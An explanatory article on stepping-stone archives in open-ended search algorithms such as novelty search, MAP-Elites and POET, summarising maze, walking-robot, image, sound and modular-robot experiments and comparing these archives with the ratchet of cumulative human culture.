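# Stepping-Stone Archives in Open-Ended Algorithms and the Comparison with Cumulative Culture

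## What are stepping stones, archives and the cultural ratchet?

A search algorithm has a computer try many possible answers to a problem and look for good ones. Some search algorithms keep an archive of the varied things they have found and use it to guide or seed later attempts. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows its methods from natural selection, have worked on such algorithms since the late 2000s. In some experiments, these algorithms found the answer sooner than a search that aimed directly for it. People who study human culture describe a process that sounds similar, in which each generation takes over the tools and knowledge of the last, changes them a little and hands them on. Whether the two are really similar depends on how the terms are defined.

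### Search by variation and selection

Suppose a baker wants a better loaf but has no theory of bread. She bakes from a recipe, changes one amount at random, such as adding a little more water, and bakes again. If the new loaf tastes better, she keeps the new recipe. Otherwise, she goes back to the old one.

An evolutionary algorithm runs much the same loop, usually on a population of recipes at once. Each recipe is a candidate, and each random change is a mutation. The baker's tasting corresponds to the objective function, which scores how close a candidate is to the goal. In evolutionary algorithms this score is called fitness, and candidates with high fitness are more likely to become parents of new ones. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that engineers find this method useful because it needs only a way to score a candidate, not an equation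 for what makes one good. Search algorithms have designed antennas that NASA flew in space.

The loop assumes that small changes to good candidates tend to produce better ones. Sooner or later the baker reaches a local optimum, a recipe that every small change makes worse. Perhaps she would like a sourdough much more, but learning to make one would take weeks of flat, unpleasant loaves, and her rule would have her throw out every one. Mouret and Clune similarly describe hard problems as ones where the search has to cross low-scoring valleys before it can reach a higher peak.

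### Deception and the stepping stone

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) attributes this failure to the objective function rather than the search method. Its example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct way to try to free them, but it doesn't work. The person must first push them together, which seems to trap them further.

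Suppose a program had to solve the finger trap, with the distance between the fingertips as its score. Pulling raises the score slightly, until the tube tightens and no further pull helps. Pushing lowers it. A search that keeps only improvements will therefore pull and get stuck, because it rejects pushing, which is the only way out. This problem is called deception, and it occurs when following the objective function leads away from the goal and into a dead end. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result from which the search can reach a later, better one. A stepping stone does not have to resemble the goal, and this one brings the fingertips closer together when the goal is to separate them.

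How common deception is depends on how it is defined, and Lehman and Stanley define it loosely. They count a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This makes deception hard to distinguish from ordinary difficulty and hard to establish before someone has tried the problem. Some earlier researchers thought the field overemphasized deception, while Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception in them are challenging. Lehman and Stanley's rule of thumb is that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a good objective function for it and the more likely the search is to go in the wrong direction.

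One remedy is to plan the stepping stones. For the finger trap, a trainer can easily do this by rewarding pushing first and pulling afterwards. Researchers have also trained neural networks this way, on graded series of tasks that each build on the one before. But planning requires knowing the path in advance, and Lehman and Stanley write that for ambitious goals the stepping stones may be "difficult or impossible to determine a priori". The basic case for an archive is that when nobody can tell which intermediate results will matter, another option is to keep many of them, including some that score badly.

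### Three jobs of an archive

An archive is a store of past solutions or behaviours that a search algorithm keeps and consults while it runs. The term covers stores that serve quite different purposes.

An archive can be a record of what a search has already found, as it is in novelty search, the algorithm that Lehman and Stanley introduced. Novelty search rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, so the program keeps a list of past behaviours for comparison. Each entry consists of a few measured features, called the behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, this might be just its final position. A candidate far from its nearest neighbours, in the list and in the current population, gets a high score, and it joins the list if the score passes a threshold. The list discourages the search from revisiting earlier behaviours and need not do anything else. Cully and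 Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, point out that the novelty archive is independent of the population that breeds. A stored behaviour can keep influencing scores for the rest of the run even if it never has another descendant.

An archive can also supply the parents of new candidates, as it does in Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses some features, for instance a robot's height and weight, and the program divides their range into a grid of cells. Each cell holds its elite, the best solution found so far with those features. The program picks an elite at random, mutates a copy and tests the result. If the cell that matches the new solution's features is empty or holds a worse one, the new solution is stored there. After an initial batch of random candidates, every candidate is a mutated copy of a solution in the archive. A slow robot can stay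 in the archive for as long as it is the fastest of the tall, heavy ones, and the program can keep using it as a parent. The search can therefore continue from low-scoring solutions that the baker's rule would have made her abandon at once.

An archive can also supply solutions to other problems. Cully and Demiris give the example that making an existing car design lighter may be quicker than inventing a new car. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built this kind of reuse into a system that invents its own problems. POET generates environments, trains an agent in each, and lets an agent replace the one in another environment if it performs better there. Wang and colleagues report that these transfers were essential to what the system as a whole could do. Something similar happens on a smaller scale in MAP-Elites when a mutated copy of one cell's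 elite is the best solution yet for a distant cell, which researchers call goal switching. Solutions can also be reused after the search has finished. Cully and Demiris describe a six-legged robot that, after unforeseen damage, picked from its stored collection a way of walking that still worked.

A single store can do more than one of these jobs, as it does in MAP-Elites. One way to tell the jobs apart is to imagine wiping the store halfway through a run. Novelty search could continue from its current population, though it might reward old behaviours as if they were new. MAP-Elites would have nothing left to breed from and would start again from random candidates. If POET lost the agents it had trained in other environments, it would have to solve each environment separately. The distinction matters for the comparison with culture because later candidates inherit nothing from an archive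 that serves only as a record.

### Culture and its ratchet

Social learning is learning under the influence of other individuals or what they have made. The influence can be as slight as drawing attention to an object. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*, describe how a chimpanzee mother's nut-cracking may draw her youngster's attention to the stone and the open nut. The youngster then works out for itself how to crack nuts. In other cases, the learner also copies the method. In an experiment they cite, 14-month-old infants watched someone bend down and switch on a light by touching a panel with their forehead, and learned to do the same. No child in the control group did this spontaneously.

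*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) defines culture as the creation, transmission and spread of traditions through social learning, where a tradition is something that a community shares and maintains over a significant period. A bumblebee that learns from another bee to prefer certain flowers has learned socially, but that alone isn't culture. By this definition, many animals have culture, including whales, apes and songbirds.

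Most of these traditions do not seem to develop any further. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives the example of meerkat pups, which learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but do not build on the behaviour. In cumulative culture, individuals modify, retain and build upon socially transmitted traits over time. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner describe the sequence. Someone starts a practice, others acquire it fairly faithfully, some of them change it to meet a new need, and the next learners acquire the changed version.

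Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner called this accumulation the ratchet effect. A mechanical ratchet has angled teeth that let a wheel turn one way and stop it from slipping back. The cultural ratchet is the retention of earlier improvements, which lets later learners start from them. It requires copying as well as invention, because an invention that nobody copies is lost when its inventor dies. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner attributed much of the effect to how faithfully humans copy, and held that no other animal had produced anything like it. Mesoudi and Thornton, who have since set out formal criteria for cumulative culture, think that some birds meet the basic ones. Humans can also lose earlier improvements. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Tasmania, where people lost complex tools, probably because changes in the population interfered with passing the skills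 on.

The violin is an example of the cultural ratchet improving a single technique. Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, traced the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors from the simple circles of tenth-century fiddles to the slender f-shapes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They showed that air flow through a hole depends much more on the length of its edge than on its area, so a long thin hole moves more air than a round one of the same area. Over those centuries, the instruments became roughly twice as efficient at radiating their lowest notes. Nia and colleagues also measured 470 instruments from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona. Over two centuries, the f-holes on these instruments grew by about 30% and the power of the lowest notes rose by about 60%.

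Nobody had to understand the acoustics for this to happen. The changes were small enough that they could have come from ordinary errors in craftsmanship, with makers then preferring to copy the more powerful instruments. This is the same loop as the baker's, spread over many lifetimes. The calculation shows that accident and selection would have been enough, but some makers may still have lengthened the holes on purpose. Nicholas Makris, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* that "we can't say" whether the makers understood that the hole should be more slender, but that they knew which instrument was the better one to copy.

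The violin is an easy case in one respect, because its design improved more or less steadily by the measure that Nia and colleagues used. A ratchet that keeps improvements is enough for such a path, but it would not help with the finger trap, where the useful move looks like a loss. Culture also has unlikely stepping stones. Mesoudi and Thornton mention the iron hinges of cathedral and castle doors, which shipbuilders later used to hang rudders. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, imagine a people who catch fish by hitting them with rocks. Someone starts throwing the rock, someone else ties a fibre to it to pull it back, others use several lines at once, and eventually the lines become a net. Someone who set out to design a net would be unlikely to start by looking for a better way to throw rocks.

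### Open-endedness

A process can accumulate improvements and still reach a point where no more are possible. Mesoudi and Thornton describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons repeatedly made the same journey, and at each "generation" the researchers replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one. The routes grew shorter over the generations, so the birds were building on what earlier birds had found. But once a pair finds the shortest route home, the route can't be improved further.

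Open-endedness is a process's capacity to keep producing new things without a limit fixed in advance. Borg and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense, and argue that human culture is open-ended while animal cultures, as far as anyone knows, are not. Wang and colleagues use it for the potential of algorithms like POET to keep creating new and more complex abilities. Both uses are informal. Lehman and Stanley remarked in 2011 that researchers had not agreed on a precise definition, and that the artificial worlds built up to then had all struggled to keep producing novelty. Researchers have since proposed formal definitions.

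A stepping-stone archive resembles a cultural ratchet in that later attempts can start from stored results. It differs in that a program copies its archive without error, has no learners in the ordinary sense, and keeps results by a rule that somebody wrote. Some researchers already apply the term "ratchet" to machines. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a population of language models that propose solutions to reasoning problems, check one another's work, and add a solution to a shared memory only if the checkers are unanimous. The models then train on the stored solutions, and their scores rose on four sets of test problems. The system is designed to imitate the cultural ratchet, but it may not share the features that make human culture so productive.

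It is also unclear whether anyone can control a process that builds on its own unforeseen results. Archives were first proposed because people often cannot identify the right stepping stones in advance, and Wang and colleagues write of the "unpredictable nature of fortuitous stepping stones" in their own system. Whoever runs such a search still decides what the program measures and which results it keeps. It is harder to say how much control those decisions give them over where the search ends up, and what they would have to give up to gain more.

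## How does novelty search find a goal it does not aim at?

Novelty search uses the goal only to determine when to stop. After each trial, the program checks whether the candidate has reached the goal, but the result does not affect which candidates reproduce. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley reported that novelty search solved a deceptive maze in 39 of 40 attempts. When the same program instead rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, it solved the maze in only three.

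### One round of the algorithm

In each round, the program runs every candidate in the population and records its behaviour descriptor, such as a maze robot's final position. It then measures how empty the surroundings of that position are. Lehman and Stanley call this measure sparseness, and define it as the mean distance from the candidate's behaviour to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

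Here x is the candidate's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to it in the current population and the archive combined. The user chooses the distance measure, dist, and the number k, which was 15 in these experiments. Candidates with the highest sparseness become the parents of the next round. Any candidate whose sparseness exceeds a threshold also enters the archive.

Suppose a behaviour is a point on a line, earlier candidates ended at 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 2. A new candidate ends at 2.5. Its two nearest neighbours are at 2 and 3, each 0.5 away, so it scores 0.5. Another candidate ends at 7. Its two nearest neighbours are at 10 and 3, which are 3 and 4 away, so it scores 3.5. If the threshold is 2, only the candidate at 7 enters the archive.

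That entry changes the scores of later candidates. Before it was added, a candidate at 7.2 would also have scored 3.5. Now its nearest neighbours are at 7 and 10, and it scores 1.5. Reaching a dead end therefore no longer gives a high score once several candidates have ended there. An objective function gives the same place the same score every time, so a search that follows one can stay in a dead end indefinitely.

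The original algorithm also adjusts its threshold, raising it when too many candidates pass and lowering it when none do, as Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) explain in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*. The basic method is still in use. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the same mean distance, but with a fixed threshold, to generate a varied set of artificial landscapes.

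### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley simulated a small robot with six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that detected the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. They searched for a network that could drive the robot to the goal within a fixed time, not for a route on a map. They evolved the networks with an existing method called NEAT, which starts with small, simple networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations.

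The researchers ran NEAT with the same settings under different scoring rules. The fitness score was higher the closer the robot ended to the goal. The novelty score was based on the squared distance between the robot's final position and those of other robots. Both scores depended only on where the robot ended. As a control, the researchers also ran NEAT with random scores.

The medium maze had dead ends that led close to the goal. Novelty search and fitness-based search each solved it in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations (trials of a single robot) and fitness-based search needed 56,334. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages, though the difference was still statistically significant. Random scoring solved the maze in 21 runs.

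In the hard maze, the robot had to pass through areas of much lower fitness before it could reach the goal. Fitness-based search, which scored robots by their distance to the goal, solved this maze in three of 40 runs, no better than random scoring, which solved it in four. Novelty search solved it in 39, after 35,109 evaluations on average. Fitness-based search failed because robots got stuck in dead ends. Maps of the final positions show them bunched up there in the fitness runs but spread fairly evenly through the maze in the novelty runs.

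Spreading out leads to the goal partly because the outer walls limit the places where a robot can end. Once robots have ended in all the nearby corners, a new robot can score well only by getting farther, which takes a network that is better at avoiding walls. The search therefore favours skill at navigation without rewarding it directly. Since the goal is one of those places, sooner or later a robot ends there. According to Lehman and Stanley, Mouret replicated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Novelty alone was again the fastest, though a combination of novelty and fitness found more exact solutions.

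### What the descriptor has to distinguish

To test how much the walls mattered, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer ones from the hard maze. Novelty search then solved it in only five of 100 runs, because robots could score well for novelty by wandering into the empty space in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, without learning anything about the maze. Fitness-based search did no better, solving it in two of 100 runs.

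The amount of detail in the descriptor mattered much less. The researchers laid a grid over the enclosed hard maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to a resolution about as fine as the original coordinates. Performance suffered only on the two coarsest. The worst was the four-by-four grid, which distinguished only 16 behaviours, but the search still succeeded after 117,107 evaluations on average. The researchers also tested a more detailed descriptor of 400 numbers, made by recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial. This did not slow the search significantly.

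Using only the fitness score as the descriptor did much more harm. Novelty search with this descriptor solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, more than ordinary fitness but far fewer than the 39. The fitness score is the same for every position at a given distance from the goal, so a robot stuck in a dead end can have the same score as one that has found the way to the other side of the wall. If the archive already holds many robots from the dead end, the useful robot gets a low novelty score. The grid merges only nearby positions, so it rarely hides a stepping stone in this way.

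The choice of descriptor thus gives the search some information about the problem. The designer does not tell the program where the goal is, but does decide that final positions matter and that the robot's speed and the shape of its path do not. This choice is easy in a maze, but *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the choice of behaviour description the most challenging part of novelty search.

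### A robot that has to walk

Lehman and Stanley also tried novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot to see whether it worked well only in mazes. The robot had hips and knees but no torso, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. The objective was to travel as far as possible in 15 seconds. Almost all early networks make the robot fall over, and a fitness score based on distance favours the ones that make it fall farthest. Lunging forward is a poor start for learning to walk, which requires a rhythm of steps, and a robot that begins to develop that rhythm may fall sooner.

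The descriptor for novelty search recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, so a new way of falling could score as well as a few good steps. After the search had used up the easy ways to fall, staying upright longer was one of the few ways left to do something different.

Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The single best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps. The average advantage is much smaller than in the hard maze. The comparison is also less even, because the novelty descriptor included the timing of the movement and the fitness score did not. Lehman and Stanley argue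 that adding timing to the fitness score would have favoured one particular style of walking.

### What the archive does

The archive in these experiments is mainly a record, since the parents come from the current population. Lehman and Stanley tested how much of this record the search needs by limiting the archive to 250 entries, the size of the population, with each new entry replacing the oldest. The search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. It took an average of 38,324 evaluations, which was not significantly different from the average without the limit.

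Gomes and colleagues tested the archive more systematically, with 180 runs for each setting across six mazes. The archive's growth rate did not significantly affect success. Choosing entries at random worked better than storing the most novel candidates, and spread the search more evenly. With k set to 5, novelty search without an archive succeeded about as often as the best versions with one. But it did worse than every other version they tried when it had no archive and averaged distances over the whole population. At least in mazes, the population can largely replace the archive if each candidate's score depends only on its closest neighbours.

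Lehman and Stanley gave the usual explanation for the archive, that it stops the search from returning to places it has already visited. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that it can instead help the search return to them. They built a toy problem in which the possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Straight-line distance made the outer turns look more novel than the inner ones, and mutations also tended to push candidates outwards. Without an archive, the population drifted to the outer edge and stayed there.

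A large archive brought the population back, because once it held enough entries from the outer turns, the inner turns scored higher for novelty. The population then swung out and in again, by less each time, until it had covered the whole spiral. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to bring it all the way back, and a population of only 30 needed more than 1,000 entries to succeed consistently. Even a very large archive may not be enough. *Towards QD-suite* (2022) describes a spiral problem that novelty search failed to cover with archives the paper calls unreasonably large.

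These results are compatible with the 250-entry maze runs because Salehi and colleagues required the search to visit the whole space, including the part behind its starting point, whereas a search for one goal can stop when it reaches that goal. Lehman and Stanley also suggest that, by the time an entry is overwritten, the current population may no longer be able to produce that behaviour, in which case losing the entry does no harm.

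A search can also draw parents from its archive, but this does not always help. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) compared searches with and without archive parents in an abstract, unbounded space with five dimensions. When the parents came from a separate population, the archive soon stopped spreading outwards and only filled gaps in the region it already covered. This took more generations when the parents came from the archive, but each generation in that version produced only one new candidate, compared with at least eight in the others. That difference alone could explain the result. Salehi and colleagues found that simply allowing parents from the archive made progress on the spiral very slow, because the program seldom picked the few entries from which it could reach somewhere new. It worked much better when the program favoured entries whose recent offspring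 had landed in empty cells.

### Is it exhaustive search in disguise?

A search that tries every possible solution will eventually find the right one, but this usually takes more computation than is feasible. Novelty search seems to have the same problem, since it tries one new thing after another with no information about where the goal is.

Lehman and Stanley reply that the number of behaviours is far smaller than the number of candidates. The successful networks in the hard maze had about 33 connections on average. Even if each connection could have only two strengths, a single wiring plan of that size would allow more than eight billion networks. But many of those networks would drive the robot into the same corner, and novelty search treats them as one behaviour. Walls limit where a maze robot can end up, just as physics and the shape of its body limit how a walking robot can move. The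 runs with random scores also count against the objection, because they used the same networks and mutations but solved the hard maze only four times in 40.

Lehman and Stanley also reply that the search reaches simple behaviours before complex ones, because NEAT starts with small networks and enlarges them. A robot that wanders chaotically usually needs a larger network than one that follows a regular rule, such as keeping to a wall, so it tends to appear later. They use this to explain why the search did not get lost among endless pointless variations when it used the descriptor with 400 numbers.

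Later evidence supports the reply about behaviours more than the one about order. Gomes and colleagues ran novelty search with a plain genetic algorithm whose networks had a fixed size of 232 connection weights, so the networks could not grow from simple to complex. With a suitable mutation rate, the genetic algorithm did as well as NEAT. Novelty search therefore did not need networks to grow gradually in these mazes, though such growth may still help in other problems.

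Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, concede part of the objection, arguing that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the possible behaviours. This is still useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. A programmer can pick a network at random but can't pick one that ends in the far corner without already having it, and random networks mostly do the same few things. On this account, novelty search finds a goal when a reasonable share of the reachable behaviours achieve it. That fits the result from the maze without outer walls, where almost all the reachable space was irrelevant and the search nearly always failed.

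Novelty search also makes the population's offspring more varied, which listing all possible solutions would not do. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) measured how widely the mutated offspring of each candidate spread over the possible outcomes. In a toy problem, the hard maze and a robot arm task, novelty search increased this spread throughout the run, while the other kinds of selection tested did not. A parent whose offspring do many different things is more likely to have one that does something new, so selecting for novelty also favors such parents.

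### When novelty helps

More recent experiments confirm that novelty search can beat reward-driven search in a deceptive maze, even when the reward-driven search is more sophisticated than the one in 2011. In *BEACON*, Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024) adapted novelty search to problems in which each trial takes substantial resources. Their method fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the outcomes of untried candidates, and tests the one whose predicted outcome is farthest from the archive. They used it to steer a ball through a maze with a misleading reward, and compared it with a method that used a similar model to predict the reward. BEACON was the only method that solved the maze in all 20 repetitions. It also did better than evolutionary novelty search, so the model accounted for much of its advantage.

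Overcoming deception does not always require a search for novelty. Boldi and Ding (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split one objective into many smaller ones and used a selection method that tends to keep candidates with different strengths. On the deceptive problems they tried, this outperformed MAP-Elites, the grid-based algorithm that seeks both variety and quality. MAP-Elites generally explored more widely on problems without deception, and they did not compare their method with novelty search. Their result suggests that the difficulty comes at least partly from combining everything into a single score, and that a user who can break the objective into parts may not need to reward variety.

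New results are not always useful, either. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolutionary searches in which language models produced the new candidates. The models that produced more novel candidates did not get better final results. Frequent small improvements predicted final results much better. This counts against treating novelty as a general sign that a search is going well, although the study did not test novelty search itself, because it measured novelty without selecting for it.

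For most practical problems, a mixture of novelty and fitness seems to work better than either alone. The simplest mixture gives each candidate a weighted sum:

score = w × fitness + (1 − w) × novelty

With w at 1 the score is ordinary fitness, and with w at 0 it is pure novelty. Across their six mazes, Gomes and colleagues found that weighting the two equally solved the task significantly more often than pure novelty search. Raising the weight on novelty to 75% removed most of the benefit, and they caution that the best weighting may depend on the task. A method that treats novelty and fitness as separate objectives also solved the task significantly more often than pure novelty search, and it explored almost as evenly.

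Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, still recommend novelty search for problems where the objective function is misleading or gives little feedback. They also extend it to several related problems at once. The searches avoid exploring the same areas but exchange useful candidates, and they report that this finds more behaviours than separate searches. But they point out that two candidates can have the same descriptor and perform very differently, and rewarding novelty alone does not favour the better one. For example, two walking robots might follow the same path at the same pace while one uses twice as much energy.

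## How does keeping many different solutions help to improve each one?

A quality-diversity algorithm looks for the best solution of each of many kinds, so it needs a score for quality and a way to tell kinds apart. For example, if two walking robots follow the same path, it keeps the one that uses less energy. Lehman and Stanley built an early version in 2011 by giving novelty search a second reward, for outperforming the 15 candidates with the most similar features. Mouret and Clune repeat the argument that a single contest of speed would set butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers, and would do little to find the fastest butterfly.

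Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simpler and gives each kind a fixed place in the archive.

### A worked example

MAP-Elites mutates a copy of a randomly chosen elite, then stores the child if the cell that matches its features is empty or holds a worse solution. Unlike in novelty search, the archive is itself the breeding population. Suppose a very small archive sorts robots by height and weight and looks like this, with each robot's speed in its cell:

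| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 2 |
| Tall | 5 | empty |

The program happens to pick the short, heavy robot, which is the slowest of the three. The mutation gives the copy longer legs and a thinner body, so it belongs in the tall, light cell. Its speed is 6, so it replaces the robot there, which has a speed of 5. The parent keeps its own cell because it is still the best short, heavy robot so far. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded that parent and could not have bred this child from it.

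This is a case of goal switching. It resembles exaptation, in which a trait that arose for one purpose comes to serve another. The same rule can also reject an improvement. If the child's speed had been 4, the program would have deleted it, even though it was twice as fast as its parent. The program would have kept a tall, heavy child with a speed of 1, because that cell was empty.

### What the first experiments found

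Goal switching can help only if mutations of one kind of solution sometimes produce good solutions of another kind. Mouret and Clune looked for this in small neural networks that viewed an eight-pixel image and had to decide whether both halves contained a certain kind of pattern. They sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with the same number of trials, even when they compared only the best network from each run. This surprised them, because the ordinary algorithm used all its trials to search for that one network. They think this happened because the problem was deceptive.

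They then traced where the elites had come from. Most had a parent in a nearby part of the grid, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But when they traced four final elites back to the start, the lineages passed through many distant regions. A typical goal switch was short, but a lineage could move a long way over many of them.

The results for simulated soft robots were less favourable. These robots consisted of blocks of muscle, soft tissue and stiff "bone", and the score was the distance they covered in ten seconds. In earlier work, researchers had tried many settings to get evolution to use more bone, with little success. Mouret and Clune made the proportion of bone one of the features, and MAP-Elites found robots ranging from flexible ones that resembled rabbits to slow ones with a heavy shell like a turtle's. But its best robot was not significantly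 faster than the best from the two comparison algorithms. Those algorithms also came closer to the best known result in the few cells they filled, probably because they used all their trials on those cells. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished. Still, the results suggest that keeping many different solutions leaves each one less improved when the number of trials is limited, and that the benefits outweigh this mainly on deceptive problems.

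### Images and sounds

Choosing features is harder for pictures than for robots. The Innovation Engine, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2015, took them from a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) describes how it worked. Each category was a cell, and an image's score in that cell was the network's confidence that the image belonged there. The search therefore optimized images for all 1,000 categories at once, including bananas and basketballs. Many of the results looked like creative depictions of real objects, and the work won an award at a university art show.

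The researchers measured goal switching by counting how often a new category champion was the child of another category's champion. This happened 17.9% of the time, according to *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar system for sounds. The sound searches used a network that recognises 521 categories, including banjos, aircraft and whistling, and there were ten runs of 300,000 trials each. On average, each category had 34.3 new champions per run, and 21.7 of them (63.2%) came from another category.

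These percentages suggest that goal switching is common mainly because there are so many other categories to draw on. They do not mean that a champion from another category makes a better parent. The program picks parents from all 521 categories, so for any given category, nearly all children come from the champions of other categories. If those children were as likely to win the category as the children of its own champion, they would account for almost all the wins. They account for only 63%, so each child of the category's own champion must have had a much better chance. The comparison is rough, because one sound can be the champion of several categories at once and the program favours parents whose children have recently succeeded.

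Some routes were still unlikely. Jónsson and colleagues divided the categories into musical and non-musical sounds and traced the ancestors of the final champions. On average, about 74 parents in a lineage came from the same group as their offspring and about ten from the other group. One lineage that led to sounds for banjo and sitar included a former champion for "echo" that had a confidence of only 0.13 out of 1.

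A more direct test is to search for each category separately and see whether the results are worse. Mouret and Clune report that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune did this and that the combined search found better solutions in each category. But when Jónsson and colleagues ran separate searches for ten of their categories, these scored higher on average than the combined search did in the same categories, though with more variation. They had not expected this and suggest that their choice of categories may explain it.

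The separate searches used 50,000 trials for each category, so covering all 521 categories would take about 26 million trials, compared with 300,000 for the combined search. Combining the searches would therefore yield far more per trial for someone who wanted all 521 sounds, though someone who wanted only a banjo sound might do better to search for that alone. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had cited efficiency in an earlier study, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which the choice between MAP-Elites and single-target evolution did not affect their results.

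The separate searches for sounds also produced much more complicated networks, which took so long to run that the researchers stopped the searches at a sixth of the usual number of trials. *AI-GAs* (2019) reports a similar pattern for images, where goal switching led to more compact and adaptable networks. It attributes this to the way a search with one objective adds any hack that raises the score, however clumsy. But compactness may not always make later learning easier. The same paper notes that networks from novelty search were also compact but did not adapt faster to new tasks.

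In all these experiments, the score was a neural network's confidence, which can be high even when the picture or sound is poor, so goal switching also helped to find solutions that scored too highly. The 2014 study showed that evolution can produce images that a network labels with high confidence but people cannot recognise. Jónsson and colleagues likewise found that many of their high-scoring sounds were not the most realistic examples of their category.

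### The ancestry of modular robots

In *MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2021), Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues examined ancestry in more detail. Their simulated robots had up to 20 modules, some rigid and some with a motorised joint. Each robot had 20 seconds to get as far as possible from its starting point. This is hard for evolution because the body and the way it moves have to suit each other, and adding one module can ruin a gait that worked before.

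They compared three algorithms, running each one 30 times with 100,000 trials per run. The first selected robots only for distance. The second also rewarded robots for having a different number of rigid or jointed modules from the rest of the population. The third was MAP-Elites, with the numbers of rigid and jointed modules as its features. It favoured parents with a high "curiosity" score, which rose by 1 whenever a parent's child entered the archive and fell by 0.5 whenever one did not.

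MAP-Elites produced the best robots, by a statistically significant margin, and was the only algorithm that consistently filled every cell. The researchers marked on the grid which cells each robot's ancestors had occupied. The search for distance alone produced large family trees, but nearly all the ancestors had similar bodies. The second algorithm maintained a fairly varied population, but each robot's ancestors were much alike, as different kinds of robot seldom gave rise to one another. With MAP-Elites, a robot's ancestors covered a much larger part of the grid.

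Nordmoen and colleagues built a linear model that used two measures of ancestry to predict the greatest distance. The first was the number of cells the ancestors had covered, and the second was the QD-score, the sum of the distances achieved by the best ancestor in each of those cells. The model accounted for about 91% of the variation in that distance (R² = 0.9084).

### Correlation and cause

That figure overstates what variety alone explains. The QD-score includes how well the ancestors performed, and a robot's recent ancestors usually perform almost as well as it does. A good robot therefore tends to have a high QD-score whether or not variety helped to produce it. Ancestral variety and distance also both tend to increase as a run goes on, which creates some correlation even if neither affects the other.

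The algorithms also differed in their settings, because the researchers tuned each one separately. The best settings for MAP-Elites changed a robot's body twice as often as those for the distance-only search, which alone would make the ancestors more varied. The curiosity score also mattered, since Nordmoen and colleagues found no measurable difference between the three algorithms in an earlier study without it. A varied archive was therefore not enough to produce the advantage within their budget, and the program also had to choose well among its stored parents.

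Another of their experiments comes closer to testing cause and effect. They moved the final populations into two harder environments, one with a raised platform and a wall and the other with rings of increasingly tall walls, and continued each search for 50,000 trials. MAP-Elites again did best. But when they gave its population to the other two algorithms as a starting point, all three did equally well. The advantage therefore came from the population, which any of the three algorithms could use. Nordmoen and colleagues suggest that this population may already have included a suitable body, which left more time to improve its movements. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quality, because the MAP-Elites population also started with better robots.

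A cleaner test is to keep the archive but forbid goal switching, so that a child can compete only for its parent's cell. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) did this with a variant of MAP-Elites in which candidates for each cell are compared on that cell's own random selection from a problem's 14 objectives. The search made fewer replacements without goal switching, so goal switching had been supplying some of the improvements. However, part of the drop is expected because each child had fewer chances to win a cell, and the number of replacements does not show how good the final solutions were.

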